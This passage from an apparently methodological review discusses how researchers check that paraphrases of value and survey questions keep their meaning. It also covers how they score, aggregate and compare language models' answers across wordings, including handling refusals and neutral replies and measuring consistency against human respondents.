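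Faghih and colleagues used the score sensibly, to discard near-copies with an overlap of 0.8 or more. The citizenship pair would pass that filter as a properly reworded question. The filter doesn't test whether the meaning stayed the same, and they relied on other checks for that.

Embedding similarity deals better with synonyms. A model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, such that sentences with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

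$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. "Without papers" and "undocumented" should score as close in meaning. But the score covers the whole sentence, and the two citizenship questions share the government, the immigrants, the country and the citizenship on offer. They differ only in the kind of obligation, which takes up a word or two. The pair would almost certainly score high, and a cut-off strict enough to reject it would probably reject many harmless rewordings too. Embeddings are good at detecting when a rewording has changed the subject, but rewordings of value questions more often change the meaning while keeping the same subject.

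*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reword factual questions and uses a separate judge to check that the meaning stays the same. It uses embeddings to reward rewordings that are far apart from each other, which suits embeddings better than checking for equal meaning.

Two-way entailment is a closer test of whether two versions ask the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If the government has a responsibility to offer a route to citizenship, then presumably it should offer one. The reverse doesn't follow, because governments should do many things they have no duty to do. A test that requires entailment in both directions should therefore reject this pair.

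An entailment model estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another, and Faghih and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75 in each direction. Whether the citizenship pair would fail depends on how finely the model distinguishes "should" from "responsibility", a distinction that everyday inferences often blur. They also gave the model questions, which don't assert anything and so can't strictly entail anything. For value items, the researcher can instead compare the statements that a "yes" to each version would affirm, such as "The government should provide a path to citizenship".

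### Another model as the judge

Faghih and colleagues combined the entailment test with a judgment by GPT-4.1-mini. They gave the model the original and the rewording and asked whether the two had the same intent, meaning, sentiment and assumptions, with nothing added or removed, and whether they could "be both answered the same way". The model had to reply with only yes or no.

This kind of judge can check thousands of pairs cheaply and can, in principle, detect a shift from "should" to "responsibility", but its weaknesses are harder to see from the output. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the rewordings, so when judging it may well miss the distinctions it tends to miss when writing. The last criterion is loose, because any two yes-or-no questions can both be answered "yes".

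Five human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the dataset. This supports the method for facts and arithmetic, though if nearly all the pairs were sound, an annotator who always said "yes" would have scored about as well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also tried adding a second judge to GPT-4.1-mini and keeping only the rewordings that both approved. GPT-5 rejected 14 per cent of what GPT-4.1-mini had approved, which reduced the average number of versions per problem from 8.44 to 7.30. GPT-5.4-mini, from the same company, rejected 48 per cent, which reduced the average to 4.37. A rewording that changes a mathematics problem will usually change the correct answer, and a judge can check for that. Judges can't make this check on value questions, so they will probably disagree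 more about them.

The pass rate also depends on how much the rewordings change the original wording. Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 judge several models' rewordings of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, passed 65 per cent of the time. Two Qwen3 models passed more than 98 per cent of the time, but mostly by changing very little. They scored 0.40 and 0.48 on a measure of diversity, while every other model scored above 0.86. DeepSeek-V3's own rewordings, which it also judged, passed 96 per cent of the time. A high pass rate can therefore mean that the model writing the rewordings preserves meaning well, that it changes little, or that it shares the judge's tendencies.

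Another reason not to use these methods unchanged for values is that Faghih and colleagues asked for some rewordings in a particular tone, including "confident" and "supportive". A supportive tone doesn't change the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it may make a question about abortion sound as if the asker has taken a side.

### Nineteen exclusions

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to ValueConsistency. The benchmark measures how well models imitate human survey respondents, including whether they change their answers between wordings about as often as people do. This part of the benchmark used the English questions that Moore and colleagues had put to human participants, which consist of 27 originals with four rewordings each, or 108 pairs.

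A script applied a fixed list of wording exclusions to the pairs and removed 19, leaving 89. The list covered changes of scope, such as "everyone" in place of "citizens", and changes of strength, such as "necessary" in place of "should". Either change can alter a person's answer, since someone may want free health care for citizens but not for every visitor, or may think that a policy should happen without thinking it necessary. Chidichimo and colleagues describe the list as a rule-based screen, not an independent human rating of equivalence.

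Changes like these are easy to find in the paraphrase sets that Moore and colleagues print as examples. One version is "Should healthcare systems be required to provide coverage for transgender-specific medical care?" and another is "Is it necessary for healthcare systems to mandate coverage for transgender-specific medical care?" The second is stronger, and it has the healthcare systems imposing the requirement instead of meeting it. In another set, a question about whether businesses should have the right to turn away LGBTQ+ customers on religious grounds becomes "Can businesses refuse service to LGBTQ+ individuals on the grounds of religious beliefs?" Read literally, that is a question about current law, and someone who hates the law might correctly answer "yes".

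ValueConsistency kept these versions after a manual review. Keeping them would probably be right in conversation, because a listener who has just heard the original will understand "can" as "should be allowed to". But a model usually receives each version in a separate prompt, without the original.

| Check | What counted as one case | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, reading by the authors | One English version, controversial topics | 654 of 657 (99.5%) |
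| Moore and colleagues, recruited raters | A whole set in German, Chinese or Japanese | 389 of 562 (69%) |
| Chidichimo and colleagues, fixed exclusions | An English original and one rewording | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| Mizrahi and colleagues, reading by one annotator | One task instruction | 90% and 84% on two benchmarks |
| Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | One rewording of a factual question | 65% to 99%, by rewriting model |

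The standard probably accounts for most of the gap between 0.6 and 18 per cent. The 27 questions are about a fifth of the controversial English ones, and their rewordings could have been worse than the rest by chance. A list of words also doesn't account for context. It would remove a paraphrase that swaps "citizens" for "everyone", even in a question about whether people should obey speed limits, where the swap is harmless. And it misses any swap its author didn't think of, which may include "can" for "should". So neither figure is an error rate for GPT-4's paraphrases.

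The stricter standard seems the better default for averaging. Discarding a good rewording reduces precision a little, and a generator can easily supply another, whereas keeping a bad one pulls the average towards the answer to a different question. Chidichimo and colleagues also scored all 108 pairs as a sensitivity analysis, which is an easy way to check whether the choice of standard matters. If putting the doubtful versions back barely changes an item's average, the choice doesn't matter much for that item.

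Fixed rules work best on errors of form, such as bad grammar. In *Mind the Language Gap*, Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) had models reword bias-testing templates with blanks for the names of social groups. The models sometimes made a plural template singular, so filling in the blanks produced "Is a men better than a women?" Telling the model in advance whether the template was singular or plural largely prevented this. A short program could catch any of these errors that remained without interpreting the question.

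### Letting people answer every version

All the checks so far rely on opinions about the questions. Another check is to have people answer the questions. Moore and colleagues gave 81 American participants every version of a question, and required them to pick out a specific word from each one to show they were paying attention. If many people switch between "yes" and "no" from one version to another, something about the versions probably differs.

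Chidichimo and colleagues found that people gave consistent answers to about 85 per cent of the pairs. It is hard to know how much of the remaining 15 per cent comes from differences in meaning, because people also change their answers when the question is identical. In a personality survey used elsewhere in the benchmark, respondents gave the same answer to a repeated item only about 73 per cent of the time. That survey had five answer options instead of two, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why a study of this kind should include an exact repeat of the original question and count against a rewording only the switching beyond the level seen with the repeat.

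The sample was also small for judging individual paraphrases. With 81 people spread over 27 questions, each question had about three respondents. If one of the three changes their answer between versions, we can't tell whether the wording or the person was responsible. Every participant also saw all five versions together, so some will have noticed the repetition and made their answers match. Others may have assumed that the versions must differ and looked for a difference.

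Giving each version to a separate random group avoids this, as the General Social Survey did with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The drawback is the number of people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two versions, when a share $p$ of people say "yes", each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

respondents. For the 39-point gap in the 1984 welfare experiment, about 25 per group would have been enough. For a gap of 5 points with opinion evenly split, it takes 1,600 per group, or 8,000 people to check five versions of a single item. Equal averages wouldn't fully settle the matter either, since two versions can get the same share of "yes" answers from different people.

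Human answers are therefore a good way to check a few paraphrases, but not to screen thousands. A researcher might collect them only for the most important items, or for pairs on which raters and model judges disagree.

### Why the tested model's answers can't decide

The answers of the model under test are a poor substitute for these checks. If nine versions get a "yes" and one gets a "no", the odd one out might ask something else, but the model might also be reacting to the wording, so the disagreement alone isn't a good reason to drop that version.

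Dropping every version that changes the model's answer would remove the variation that the study is trying to measure. Suppose a model says "yes" to seven of ten versions, including the original, and "no" to the other three. Its average is 70 per cent "yes". If a researcher keeps only the versions that get the same answer as the original, seven remain, the average rises to 100 per cent, and the model looks perfectly consistent. If the original had been one of the three "no" versions, the same rule would have deleted seven versions and produced an average of 0 per cent, and the model would have looked just as consistent. The result would depend entirely on the wording of the original, which the paraphrases were supposed to prevent.

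The rule also gives different results for different models. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28 per cent on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 per cent. Whether the two words mean the same thing can't depend on the model. If each model had its own approved set of versions, the models' scores would no longer be comparable.

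Consistent answers aren't good evidence that the versions ask the same thing, either. Some versions of the questions about transgender health care and about businesses refusing service change the strength or subject of the question, yet these come from the topics on which Moore and colleagues found answers most consistent across paraphrases. Answers about abortion were among the least consistent, although versions such as "Do you think abortion should be legally allowed?" and "Do you believe that abortion should be a legal option?" mean nearly the same thing. Dropping versions because their answers were inconsistent would have removed good paraphrases of the abortion question and kept faulty ones on the other two topics.

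Selecting in the opposite direction causes trouble as well. Yu and colleagues wanted rewordings that expose a model's weaknesses, so in the second stage of training they rewarded only those that led a model to a wrong answer, provided that the judge had approved the meaning. They acknowledge that the judge can err, and this kind of selection concentrates its errors. Suppose that 4 per cent of approved rewordings really ask something different, and that these change the answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the sound ones. Among the rewordings that change the answer, the share of faulty ones is

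$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 0.2,$$

five times their share in the whole set.

Using human answers to check the versions doesn't raise the same problem when a study measures only a model. It does when the study compares a model's consistency with people's, as the Artificial Societies Benchmark does, because removing every version that people answered inconsistently would make them look more consistent than they are. Chidichimo and colleagues avoided the problem for the model by fixing their exclusions before they had any model results, and for people by basing the exclusions on wording instead of answers.

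A surprising answer can still be a good reason to reread a version of the question. But rereading only the versions that gave surprising answers risks rejecting some that ask the same thing, because a determined reader can find a small difference in meaning between almost any two sentences. It is fairer to mix them with versions that didn't change the answer and have someone who doesn't know which are which check them all.

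## Turning many answers into one score

Once a set of versions has passed its checks, the researcher runs it through the model and collects hundreds or thousands of replies. To turn these into a result such as "0.62 on support for euthanasia", the researcher makes a series of decisions, which papers often cover in a sentence or two. Some hardly affect the result, but others, such as what to do with replies of "it depends", can make a correlation appear or vanish.

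### Reading each reply

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models, each with a choice of two actions. They define the likelihood of an action as the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing it:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the scenario and $c(a)$ is the set of all texts that express a preference for action $a$, such as "B" or "I would slow down and wait". Nobody can list the whole set, so researchers approximate it.

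One approximation uses the option probabilities that Johnson rescaled to add up to one. It needs only one call per prompt and gives the same result on every repeat, but it counts only one wording of each option. If a chat model would normally begin with "My answer is", the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first word describe a reply it would rarely give. Longer options also tend to get lower likelihoods, because each extra token (a word or part of a word) multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) scores short answer codes instead, which largely avoids the length problem.

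The alternative is to send the same prompt $M$ times and count the share of replies that choose each option. Scherrer and colleagues did this at temperature 1, with ten replies per prompt for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones. Shares estimated from five replies are coarse because they can only be multiples of 0.2. But sampling works on models whose probabilities aren't available, and it also shows how often a model refuses. Researchers can let the model write freely and have another model classify the text, or they can restrict replies to the listed options. *QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to models, supports all of these methods.

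The method used to extract a model's answers affects how consistent they are across question formats. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated survey answers, with the options written out or lettered, and in original or reversed order. For the largest models, agreement across these formats (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.27 when reading the first token's probabilities, 0.74 when restricting the model to the listed options, and 0.76 when classifying free text. The researchers advise against the token methods. However, their models were predicting the answers of described people, so the ranking of methods may differ when a model answers for itself.

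A single reply at temperature zero takes even less compute, but it can overstate how strongly the model favors an answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on each of ten versions of a question. At temperature zero it will answer "yes" all ten times, and its score will be 1 instead of 0.55. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities at the final answer depend on that reasoning, so the researcher needs several samples even when the probabilities are available.

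### Putting the answers the same way round

Before answers are averaged, the same position must get the same score in every prompt. When the options are reordered, the program records which one was labelled "A" each time. The meaning of "yes" also varies with the question. In the controversial American questions of ValueConsistency, "yes" expressed support for the topic only 65 per cent of the time. For example, "yes" to "Do you support the concept of factory farming?" counts as opposition to animal rights. Moore and colleagues therefore converted each answer into "supports" or "opposes".

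Polarity reversal allows the researcher to estimate the position and the answering habit separately. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models in six languages about up to 105 moral stories, with questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the same question with "right". Let $q_p$ be the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question says "wrong", and $q_{np}$ the share that call it wrong when the question says "right". Then

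$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_p + q_{np}), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_p - q_{np}),$$

where $s$ is the judgment and $b$ is the bias from the choice of word. If $q_p$ is 0.60 and $q_{np}$ is 0.82, then $s$ is 0.71 and $b$ is $-0.11$. That happens to be the average bias they found for plain yes-or-no questions, a lean towards "no". A study that asked only the "wrong" version would have scored this model 11 points too low.

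Replies to negative questions are harder to convert into scores. In reply to "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", "yes" can mean "yes, I agree" or "yes, that's right, I don't". Huang, Lu and Cai classified the same replies twice, once with a fixed rule for the opening "yes" or "no" and once by having Claude Sonnet 5 judge the whole sentence. The two results differed for 3.3 per cent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 per cent of replies to negative ones. Even in English, "yes" nearly always affirmed the opinion named in the question after "Don't you think?", but did so only 22 per cent of the time after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?"

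More repeats can't correct a scoring rule that reverses the meaning of an answer. Huang, Lu and Cai recommend either reading the whole sentence, or attaching each letter to a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and balancing the orders and wordings.

For items with ordered options, a common rule, which *Do LLMs Have Values?* follows, spaces the options evenly from 0 to 1, so four options score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The score for each version of the question is the average of these numbers, weighted by the option probabilities. Even spacing assumes that the step from "not very important" to "rather important" is as large as the step from "rather important" to "very important", which nobody has shown for a language model.

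### Refusals and "it depends"

The easiest way to handle a refusal is to drop it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* excludes both refusals and "I don't know" answers. Dropping refusals does no harm if they are rare or unrelated to the answer the model would otherwise have given. But a model might well refuse more often on paraphrases where it would have taken an unpopular side.

The possible damage is easy to calculate. If a share $r$ of the replies is missing and a share $p$ of the remaining ones says "yes", the share of "yes" among all the replies must lie between

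$$(1-r)\,p \quad \text{and} \quad (1-r)\,p + r.$$

The gap between these bounds is $r$. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions and reported how often they got a usable answer. The rate ranged from 99.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 with no country named to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it predicted the answers of people in a named country. With 79 per cent coverage and 60 per cent "yes" among the usable answers, the bounds are 0.47 and 0.68, so we can't tell whether "yes" has a majority. With 99.7 per cent coverage, the bounds are only 0.003 apart, so dropping the refusals is fine.

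Scherrer and colleagues also dropped invalid replies, but when a prompt produced no valid reply, they entered 0.5 for it. This keeps every prompt in the average but records an answer the model never gave. A model that picks the same action on three prompts and refuses three others would score 0.75, and would look inconsistent even though its valid replies all agreed.

Neutral replies are different, because "it depends on the circumstances" may accurately describe the model's position. The bounds above treat it as a hidden "yes" or "no". It is usually better to count neutral replies as a separate category and report their share separately from the split among the other replies. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does something similar for non-answers. It codes each reply as answered or not and tests whether the rate of non-answers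 differs between Chinese and English. The same test would show whether one wording draws more refusals than another.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* how much depends on this choice. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time. Each pair appeared in both orders and in five templates with the same structure but different phrasing, which makes $16 \times 15 \times 5 = 1{,}200$ prompts. The models could choose one of the two values or give a neutral reply, "equal" or "it depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of replies were neutral. The researchers pooled the templates, dropped the neutral replies and ranked the values by how often each won the remaining comparisons.

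They then compared this ranking with one from the same model's choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the rank correlation was about 0.2. When it could be neutral about the abstract values but not in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could be neutral in both, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them. Across 16 models, those with higher scores on an index of general capability had better-matched rankings when they could be neutral only about the abstract values (a correlation of 0.58), but not under the other two protocols ($-0.2$ and $-0.04$).

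Mahajan and colleagues think that allowing neutral answers filters out weak preferences, leaving the strong ones that also guide the model's choices. That is plausible, but it can leave very few answers to score. They excluded only models with more than 99 per cent neutral replies, so a model with 98 per cent would be included, and its ranking of 16 values would be based on 24 decisive answers. The two neutral options also came last in every template, in the same order, so pooling the templates would not reveal a tendency to pick the last letters.

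The researchers dropped neutral replies because keeping them would have produced many ties. But ties are a fair description of a model that mostly declines to rank the values. For the dilemmas, they used Elo, a rating system designed for chess that gives each player half a point for a draw. An "equal" reply could count as a draw, but "it depends" probably shouldn't, because the model might take a firm side if it knew more.

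### Combining the versions of one item

The usual summary of an item is the mean over its versions. Scherrer and colleagues define it in a general form, which they call the marginal action likelihood:

$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of question forms, $z(x)$ is the scenario written in form $z$, and $p(z)$ is the weight of that form. The six forms combined three templates with two orders of the actions. The model had to answer with a letter in one template, repeat its preferred action in another, and say whether it preferred one action over the other in the third. The scenario's wording was the same in all six forms.

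Ideally the weights would match how often people ask the question in each form. Nobody knows those frequencies, so Scherrer and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and use equal weights themselves, which reduces the formula to an ordinary average. Equal weighting is still a choice, because if seven of ten paraphrases are formal, the formal ones carry 70 per cent of the weight.

Majority vote instead takes the model's preferred answer to each version and reports the most common one, $\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y n_i(y)$, where $n_i(y)$ again counts the versions of item $i$ that produced answer $y$. It suits options with no natural order, which can't be meaningfully averaged. But it gives the same result for six votes against four as for ten against none, so researchers should report the size of the majority too.

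The median is the middle score when the scores for all versions are put in order. One odd version usually can't move it far. If nine versions score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.82. This is an advantage if the odd version is a bad paraphrase, but a drawback if it is a good one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) favors means in AI evaluation because medians hide what happens at the extremes. The median can also change sharply when the answers are yes or no. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, five of each give a median and mean of 0.5, but changing one "no" to "yes" raises the median to 1 and the mean only to 0.6.

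A multilevel model estimates the typical answer and the wording variance together. For reply $r$ to version $j$ of item $i$, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a simple form is

$$y_{ijr} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + a_i + w_{ij},$$

$$a_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_a^2), \qquad w_{ij} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma_w^2).$$

The overall level is $\mu$, the item's departure from it is $a_i$, and the effect of a particular wording is $w_{ij}$. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize grammar, uses the same structure with an effect for each training run instead of each wording. The wording effect is "random" because the model treats the versions as draws from a larger population of wordings and estimates their spread, $\sigma_w$. The model also pulls the estimate for a version with few usable replies towards the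 item's average, which helps when refusals have left some versions with almost no data.

Repeats of one version share its $w_{ij}$, so twenty replies to the same wording don't count as twenty independent pieces of evidence about the item. The researcher still needs repeats, because a single yes-or-no reply per version can't separate $w_{ij}$ from noise. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across benchmarks and languages, leaves out an effect for each combination of model, benchmark and language for the same reason, since it has only one observation per combination. If the same ten instructions go with every item, they should have their own effect, shared across all items.

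Converting $\mu + a_i$ back to a probability gives the chance of a "yes" for a typical wording, which is easy to mistake for the average over wordings. If $\mu + a_i$ is 1 and $\sigma_w$ is 2, the typical wording gets "yes" 73 per cent of the time, but the average over wordings is about 65 per cent. For a balanced set with few refusals, the plain mean is simpler and estimates the average over wordings, which is usually the quantity of interest. The multilevel model is most useful for estimating $\sigma_w$ and handling uneven data.

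### Versions before items

A value normally has several items, and these may have different numbers of versions. Johnson combined each item's paraphrases into one distribution before going further, and this order of work affects the result. Suppose that one item has 20 versions averaging 0.9 and another has 6 averaging 0.3. Pooling all 26 answers gives

$$\frac{20 \times 0.9 + 6 \times 0.3}{26} \approx 0.76,$$

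while averaging the two item scores gives 0.6. The first item doesn't say more about the value because someone found it easier to paraphrase. In general, with $I$ items and $J_i$ versions of item $i$, the score is

$$V = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left(\frac{1}{J_i}\sum_{j=1}^{J_i} s_{ij}\right),$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of version $j$, already turned the right way round. Wedgwood and colleagues apply the same idea to the survey's checklists, which the World Values Survey stores as separate questions. They average the entries of a checklist first and then give it the weight of one question, so a long list doesn't dominate.

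The rule also applies inside an item. Huang, Lu and Cai first average the repeats of each exact prompt, then the option orders, then the two polarities, and finally the pairs of words such as "wrong" and "right". If refusals leave 18 replies in one option order and 6 in the other, pooling all 24 would give the first order three times the weight of the second, and the effect of order would no longer cancel out. They also drop a story's score for a pair of words if either polarity has no decisive reply.

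### Two models that average 0.5

Suppose two models answer ten versions of "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The first gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every version. The second gives "yes" a probability of 1 on five versions and "no" a probability of 1 on the other five. Both average 0.5 for "yes", even though the first model favors neither answer on any version and the second gives a firm answer that depends entirely on the wording.

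Scherrer and colleagues designed two measures that separate these cases. Question-form consistency, or QF-C, compares the answers to each form with the average over forms:

$$\text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \text{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar{p}), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where $p_z$ is the distribution of answers to form $z$ and $\bar{p}$ is the mean of these distributions. For the steady model every $p_z$ equals $\bar{p}$, so QF-C is 1. For the split model each term is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, so QF-C is 0. (Scherrer and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm, but they equate an entropy of 0.7 with a split of about 80 to 20, which is right only for base 2.)

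Their other measure, QF-E, is the average entropy of the answers to each form. Entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$, which for two options runs from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for an even split. With equal weights the two measures fit together exactly:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \text{QF-E} + (1 - \text{QF-C}).$$

The uncertainty of the average is the average uncertainty within each form plus the disagreement between forms. This sum is $1 + 0 = 1$ for the steady model and $0 + 1 = 1$ for the split model.

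Real models differed in the same way. In the clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, several small models looked undecided on average. The smallest OpenAI models were fairly certain on each form of the question but changed their answers with the template and the order of the actions. The smallest models from Google and BigScience were about as consistent as other open models but uncertain on each form.

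Moore and colleagues use a related measure. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$D_{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

For each set of paraphrases, they find the central distribution $C^*$ with the smallest total divergence from all the versions, and report the average divergence from it. The score is 0 for perfect consistency, and they give its ceiling as about 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three. The split model reaches the ceiling. Its central distribution is an even split, for which the formula gives 0.216 with natural logarithms. The square root of 0.216 is 0.46, and the same calculation for three options gives 0.56, so the published scores seem to be square roots of the printed formula. Adding a neutral option raises the ceiling, so scores with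 and without one can be compared only as shares of their ceilings.

| Summary of the ten versions | Steady model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Majority vote | Tie | Tie |
| Entropy of the average | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation across versions | 0 | 0.5 |
| QF-E | 1 | 0 |
| QF-C | 1 | 0 |
| Score used by Moore and colleagues | 0 | 0.46 |

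The measures of spread disagree more in less extreme cases. If only one of ten firm answers differs from the rest, $1 - \text{QF-C}$ is still 0.47, nearly half its maximum. Moore and colleagues chose their measure over entropy partly because it falls faster as agreement grows. Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, so a switch from "very important" to "rather important" counts as much as a switch to "not at all important". The standard deviation of the scores suits such items better. With four options, QF-C can fall as low as $-1$ unless the researcher divides the disagreement term by $\log_2 4$.

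With only one sampled reply per version, none of these measures can reliably tell the two models apart. The steady model would give a mix of "yes" and "no" answers much like the split model's, with exactly five of each about a quarter of the time. Sending the same ten prompts again would distinguish them, because the split model would repeat its pattern and the steady model would change about half its answers. In the multilevel model, with enough repeats, $\sigma_w$ would be near zero for the steady model and very large for the split one.

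A measure of spread also doesn't show which versions got which answer. If the split model supports euthanasia on the five versions that use "acceptable" and opposes it on the five that use "wrong", it is answering "yes" to every version, and $b$ is 0.5. If its answer changes with the order of the options, the cause may be position lock. If it answers "yes" to versions about morality and "no" to versions about the law, the set probably contains two questions.

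The mean should therefore be reported with other statistics. For the split model, a useful entry would give a mean of 0.50, a standard deviation across versions of 0.50, an average entropy within versions of 0, and a refusal rate of 4 per cent, which puts bounds of 0.48 and 0.52 on the mean. It would also give the standard error, the means for each option order and polarity, the share of neutral replies, and the rules for reading and weighting the answers. A file with the score of every version would let readers calculate other statistics themselves.

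## How far answers move when the wording changes

Suppose a model changes its answer to 8 per cent of questions when someone rewords them. The rewording explains those changes if the model always gives the same answer to an identical prompt, but not if it also changes 8 per cent of its answers when the prompt is simply repeated. Wording variance therefore means little without repeat variance. Few studies report both, and some that do calculate them in ways that aren't comparable.

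### Large models and 81 people

In 2024 Moore and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that large models (those with at least 34 billion parameters) were about as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 Americans who answered the same questions. These models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks. Röttger and colleagues had found much less consistency across paraphrases in Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which are smaller or older models.

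The comparison with people probably overstates the models' relative consistency. Moore and colleagues used the models' probabilities for each option, while each person had to answer "yes" or "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on one version of a question and 0.45 on another has an inconsistency score of about 0.04. A person who is just as undecided and switches from "yes" to "no" scores 0.46, the maximum. People also sometimes change their answer when asked the identical question twice. The human scores include this random variation, which nobody measured, while using probabilities removes it from the models' scores.

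Surprisingly, base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, were mostly more consistent than their chat versions. The clearest figures compare answers to different questions on the same topic, rather than to paraphrases, and lower scores mean more consistency. Llama 3's base version averaged 0.12, its chat version 0.19 and people 0.29. The base version scored between 0.07 and 0.20 on every topic, while the chat version ranged from 0 to 0.45 and people from 0 to 0.44. The base version may not have leaned towards any position, since a model that puts about half its probability on "yes" whatever the question would also produce low, even scores. Moore and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

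### Eight models that never switched

Two years later, Chidichimo and colleagues put the same American questions to nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. People had answered about 85 per cent of the paraphrase pairs consistently. Llama 4 Scout was consistent on about 90 per cent, and the other eight models on 100 per cent.

The test made agreement easy. Each prompt contained all five versions of a question, and the model returned its five answers as one list. Because the versions were nearly the same and its earlier answers were in view, the model only had to repeat its first answer. The human participants also saw the versions together, so the comparison with them is fair in this respect. But most studies send each paraphrase in its own prompt, and a perfect score on this test doesn't show that a model would give matching answers across separate prompts.

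The benchmark also showed the options in one fixed order, because the original data didn't record how the order had varied between participants. A model with position lock would therefore have scored 100 per cent. The sample was also small, with models standing in for 64 of the 81 participants across 27 topics, or roughly 210 pairs per model. The prompts for this test didn't describe the person the model was replacing, so runs on the same topic could differ only by chance.

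Another part of the benchmark suggests that the list accounted for some of the consistency. Chidichimo and colleagues gave the models descriptions of real people and asked them to answer a personality survey one item at a time. The survey contained three pairs of identically worded items. Gemma gave the same answer to both copies 99 per cent of the time and Scout 93 per cent. Qwen, which never switched its answers between reworded value questions, matched only 54 per cent of the time, well below the 73 per cent for people. The five answer options and the personas may account for some of the switching, but a model as consistent as the first test implied should have done better on the second.

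Chidichimo and colleagues count 100 per cent as a failure because a simulated population's answers should change about as much as a real population's. The same figure would be a good result for someone measuring the model's own values, if it held up when each prompt contained only one version of the question.

### One version per prompt

Thin evidence suggests that models' moral verdicts mostly stay the same when a scenario is reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models available in spring 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5) 100 moral scenarios, which included ten pairs of paraphrases. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, whether its reasoning was switched on or off.

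Madur also sent every prompt three times. Depending on the model and setting, the three verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. One switch in ten pairs is therefore not much more than chance might produce, and ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that is 90 per cent consistent from one that is nearly perfect. Some variation appeared even at temperature zero, so studies that rely on that setting to rule out chance have reduced the variation between repeats but perhaps not eliminated it.

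Alhetelah and Ahmad used far more questions but older models. They put their 200 opinion questions to five models at temperature zero. On average, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer to 90 or 91 per cent of a question's paraphrases. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B had somewhat lower averages.

The models differ more in Cohen's kappa. Kappa for answers to the original questions against answers to the paraphrases was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three steadier models and only 0.31 for the other two. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 probably repeated the same answer for nearly every question, which would also explain why they agreed with each other 92.9 per cent of the time.

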